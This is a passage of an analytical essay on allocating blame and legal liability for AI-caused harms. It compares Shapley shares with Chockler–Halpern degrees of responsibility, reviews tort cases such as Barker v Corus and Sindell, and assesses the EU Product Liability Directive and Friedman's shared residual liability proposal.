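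Using it requires knowing what every possible group would achieve, and nobody knows this for many important lumps. Their main example is the end of harmful customs that people follow because everyone else does. Foot-binding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up, but nobody could have known beforehand how large that minority had to be. Past cases are a poor guide because they are few and differ in important ways.

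A safety standard for AI companies could work in the same way, if most companies would adopt it only after enough others had. If the companies were alike, they would have equal Shapley shares of the benefit whatever the tipping point was, so a campaigner could not learn from those shares whether to persuade one more company or six.

### Degrees of blame

Computer scientists have tried to quantify blame directly. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined an actor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other people's behaviour that would make it depend on this actor. If a motion passes by 6 votes to 5, each vote for it was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If it passes by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

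The table compares this measure with the shares used so far. Each is a fraction of a catastrophe, except in the last row, where it is a fraction of the decision.

| Case | With-and-without | Shapley | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, either one enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Three companies, all necessary | 1 each | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| Provider and nine fine-tuners, any one enough | 1; 0 each | 0.9; 0.01 each | 1; 1/9 each |
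| Vote of 11 to 0 | 0 each | 1/11 each | 1/6 each |

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one. This seems closer to how people talk about fault than the Shapley value, since three conspirators who were all necessary to a murder are each fully guilty of it. The measure also gives each of the nine fine-tuners a ninth instead of a hundredth.

Chockler and Halpern define an actor's blame as its degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. If Y thought there was an 80 percent chance that X would release an equivalent model, Y's blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6.

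Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, add the cost of acting differently. In their example, a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to do so and overfishes too. None of them could have changed the outcome alone, but the group is plainly to blame if its members could have come to an agreement. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blame for groups:

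group blame = (fall in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N

The fall in the chance of harm is how much the group could have lowered that chance by acting together, and the extra cost includes the cost of reaching agreement. N, a number larger than any cost, determines how strongly cost counts as an excuse. If a group had several alternatives, its blame is the highest value calculated for any of them.

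Next they divide the whole group's blame among its members. They require that the shares add up to the group's blame and that actors who add the same amount to the blame of every group they could join get equal shares. They also require that if an actor adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions.

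If acting differently cost nothing, each group's blame would be the risk that its members could have removed by staying out, and the shares in the supply-chain case would again be 5.5, 4 and 2.5 points. Including costs changes the shares, which helps answer the earlier complaint that the Shapley value ignores a cheap filter. Suppose nobody could reasonably expect any of the companies to close, but the deployer could have cut the risk from 12 to 5 percent with a filter costing a tenth of N. Every group that includes the deployer then has a blame of 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 points, and every other group has none, so the deployer bears all 6.3 points.

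If the provider could also have hardened its safeguards, cutting the risk to 6 percent at a cost of half of N, the provider's blame on its own is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Taking both precautions would have removed more risk, but the cost is too high for this to raise the two actors' joint blame. The provider's share is then 1.5 points and the deployer's 4.8.

The blame X and Y bear depends on whether they could have made a deal. If an agreement to withdraw both models would have cost a fifth of N, the pair's blame is 8 points, or 4 each. If an agreement was impossible, neither has any blame. Friedenberg and Halpern accept the same result for fishermen who have no common language. This result gives companies a reason to avoid learning whether an agreement is possible, unless an outsider judges them by what they ought to have believed, which the definition allows.

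Their longest example shows that these shares can change in unexpected ways. A committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wants passed, and each member could have put pressure on the others. Given one member's beliefs, the group's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost her a quarter as much, her share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs who voted for the bill still has a share of 0.022, because she could have pressed the others harder. If pressure had been less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but the first member's share would rise slightly to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more.

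Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient. His argument may well apply to the 6 points that exist only when the provider, fine-tuner and deployer all take part. Splitting those points equally doesn't show what each of them contributed.

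Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on the Shapley value tend to assign the most blame to whoever contributes most. Suppose an AI system does 900 of an office's 1,000 tasks and fails at 1 percent of them, while a person does the other 100 and fails at 3 percent. The AI accounts for 9 of the 12 failures, although the person is three times as error-prone. Nine-twelfths is the AI's correct share of the harm, but most people wouldn't accept it as the AI's share of the blame. The earlier remedy, comparing each actor with one that takes reasonable care, removes much of the problem. If 1 percent is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve, the AI has no avoidable failures and the person has two.

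Qi and colleagues study systems in which an AI passes uncertain cases to a person. If the AI keeps a case and gets it wrong, they hold the AI and whoever designed the hand-over rule responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. If the AI hands the case over and the person gets it wrong, the person is responsible. When the person would have made the same mistake as the AI, handing the case over would have changed nothing, so the AI and the designer are responsible because they fell short of a standard. The framework doesn't divide the responsibility between them.

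### Why courts often refuse to divide

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm if it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is a with-and-without comparison for a single event, and it fails in the same way when causes are redundant. Suppose the asbestos worker whom Williams and colleagues mention breathed equal amounts of dust at five mines, and the dust from any four would have made him ill. He would have fallen ill even if any one of the mines had exposed him to no dust, so under the test none of them caused his illness.

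American courts have long refused to let defendants escape this way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each of several acts as a cause if each would have been enough by itself to produce the harm. Some courts instead ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Both approaches count all the defendants as causes without assigning them shares.

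Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one liable defendant, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others. If the supply-chain companies are liable for $120 million, the victim can collect it all from the provider. If a court divided the final burden by Shapley shares, the provider could recover $40 million from the fine-tuner and $25 million from the deployer. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt, the provider and deployer bear its $40 million. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim would bear that loss.

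Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that joint and several liability means the law regards every defendant as fully to blame. They think it more likely that the law also serves other purposes, such as compensating victims, and that degrees of blame matter when defendants divide the damages among themselves. They cite Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez (2016), who applied the Shapley value to cases in which each wrongdoer's act affects the damage done by later wrongdoers, and found that it agreed well with some past judgments.

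British asbestos cases show how much it matters who bears the share of a party that cannot pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that employers who had negligently exposed a worker to asbestos each owed damages only in proportion to their contribution to the risk. This is almost exactly the division that the methods in the earlier sections aim for. Many of the employers no longer existed, so victims would have lost much of their compensation. Within three months Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which restored full liability for every responsible employer in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

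Courts have also divided liability by share when a victim can't identify who caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours because her mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each owed damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills.

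In 1989, in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, New York's highest court went further by basing each company's payment on the risk it had created for the public as a whole. A company had to pay even if it proved that it hadn't sold the pills in question.

Dividing damages by market share works for DES because the pills were identical and there were many victims. A company that sold 20 percent of the pills probably harmed about 20 percent of the victims, so paying a fifth of everybody's damages roughly covers the harm it caused. This averaging doesn't work for a single AI catastrophe. If a terrorist used one of several equivalent models and nobody could tell which, dividing the damages by market share would make several companies pay for what one model did. Models also differ in their safeguards, which market share doesn't measure. Courts have mostly declined to extend the rule beyond DES, often because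 other products weren't uniform enough.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of the required facts when a case is too technical for the victim to prove.

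When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes them jointly and severally liable. A company's liability to the victim doesn't fall because someone else's act contributed to the damage. The Directive leaves national law to decide how the companies divide the compensation among themselves. But a company that builds a small software firm's component into its product can't recover money from that firm if it agreed by contract not to.

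A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A modification is substantial if product-safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, it is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

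This test is better than the EU AI Act's computing-power threshold for becoming a model provider when dealing with fine-tuners who strip out safeguards, because it depends on how the change affected the risk. But the test also requires that the change be unforeseen, and the removal of an open model's safeguards is so predictable that a fine-tuner could argue that the provider's own risk assessment had covered it.

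The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. The original manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its control. But the Directive's definition of control includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to, so a provider that lets customers fine-tune its model through an API may remain liable for the result. A provider has a better defence if someone altered its published weights without its involvement. Victims could still argue that a model was defective from the start if anyone can remove its safeguards in an afternoon.

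The Directive would leave some losses from a catastrophe uncompensated. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a business's losses when a power grid fails. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Joint and several liability can't fully compensate victims if the liable companies together don't have enough money.

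### Sharing what one company cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that every AI company would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. For comparison, the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that, and victims bear the rest.

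Under Friedman's proposal, if one frontier company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, all the others would have to cover the rest. He bases this on US state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay the claims of a failed member. Each company's share would be proportional to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses similar formulas to decide how much to charge banks.

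Suppose developer A from the independent case causes $500 billion of damage and has only $200 billion. If B and C divide the remaining $300 billion in proportion to their Shapley shares of 16.2 and 7.7 points, B pays about $203 billion and C about $97 billion. Neither has done anything wrong. Their shares of the risk work here as an insurance premium for belonging to a dangerous industry and do not measure blame.

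Friedman expects this to change how companies behave before anything goes wrong. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, share tools that make everyone's systems safer, and agree on safety practices and outside audits. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to allow such agreements. Companies also know more than regulators and can act faster.

The worry is that a company will take more risks if its rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had spent everything it had. He notes that this might destroy a company on the verge of a valuable safety discovery, and discusses alternatives such as having rivals pay once damages pass a fixed sum, or treating their payments as loans. He also argues that the same worry applies to the present system, in which the public bears whatever the company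 cannot pay. Shifting that cost to rivals at least puts it on companies that can help reduce the risk.

The formula for riskiness seems to me the weaker part of the plan. Friedman wants companies to pay less as they become safer, but computing power, model size and revenue don't fall when a company improves its safeguards. A careful company with a large model would pay more than a reckless one with a small model, so the formula would mainly discourage growth. Measuring riskiness properly would require estimates of the group risks, which nobody can yet make reliably. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, Friedman also mentions the need to define which companies belong to the scheme, which is again the problem of listing the actors. A company just below the threshold for membership would owe nothing for another company's catastrophe.

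Shared residual liability also depends on a court first finding one company liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If X's and Y's models were both available and nobody could tell which one an attacker used, the victims would face the asbestos worker's problem before any residual payment came due. The scheme also can't pay out more than the whole industry is worth. If a catastrophe cost as much as the pandemic, even joint payment by every frontier company could leave most of the damage uncompensated, and if it destroyed the courts, there would be no payment at all.
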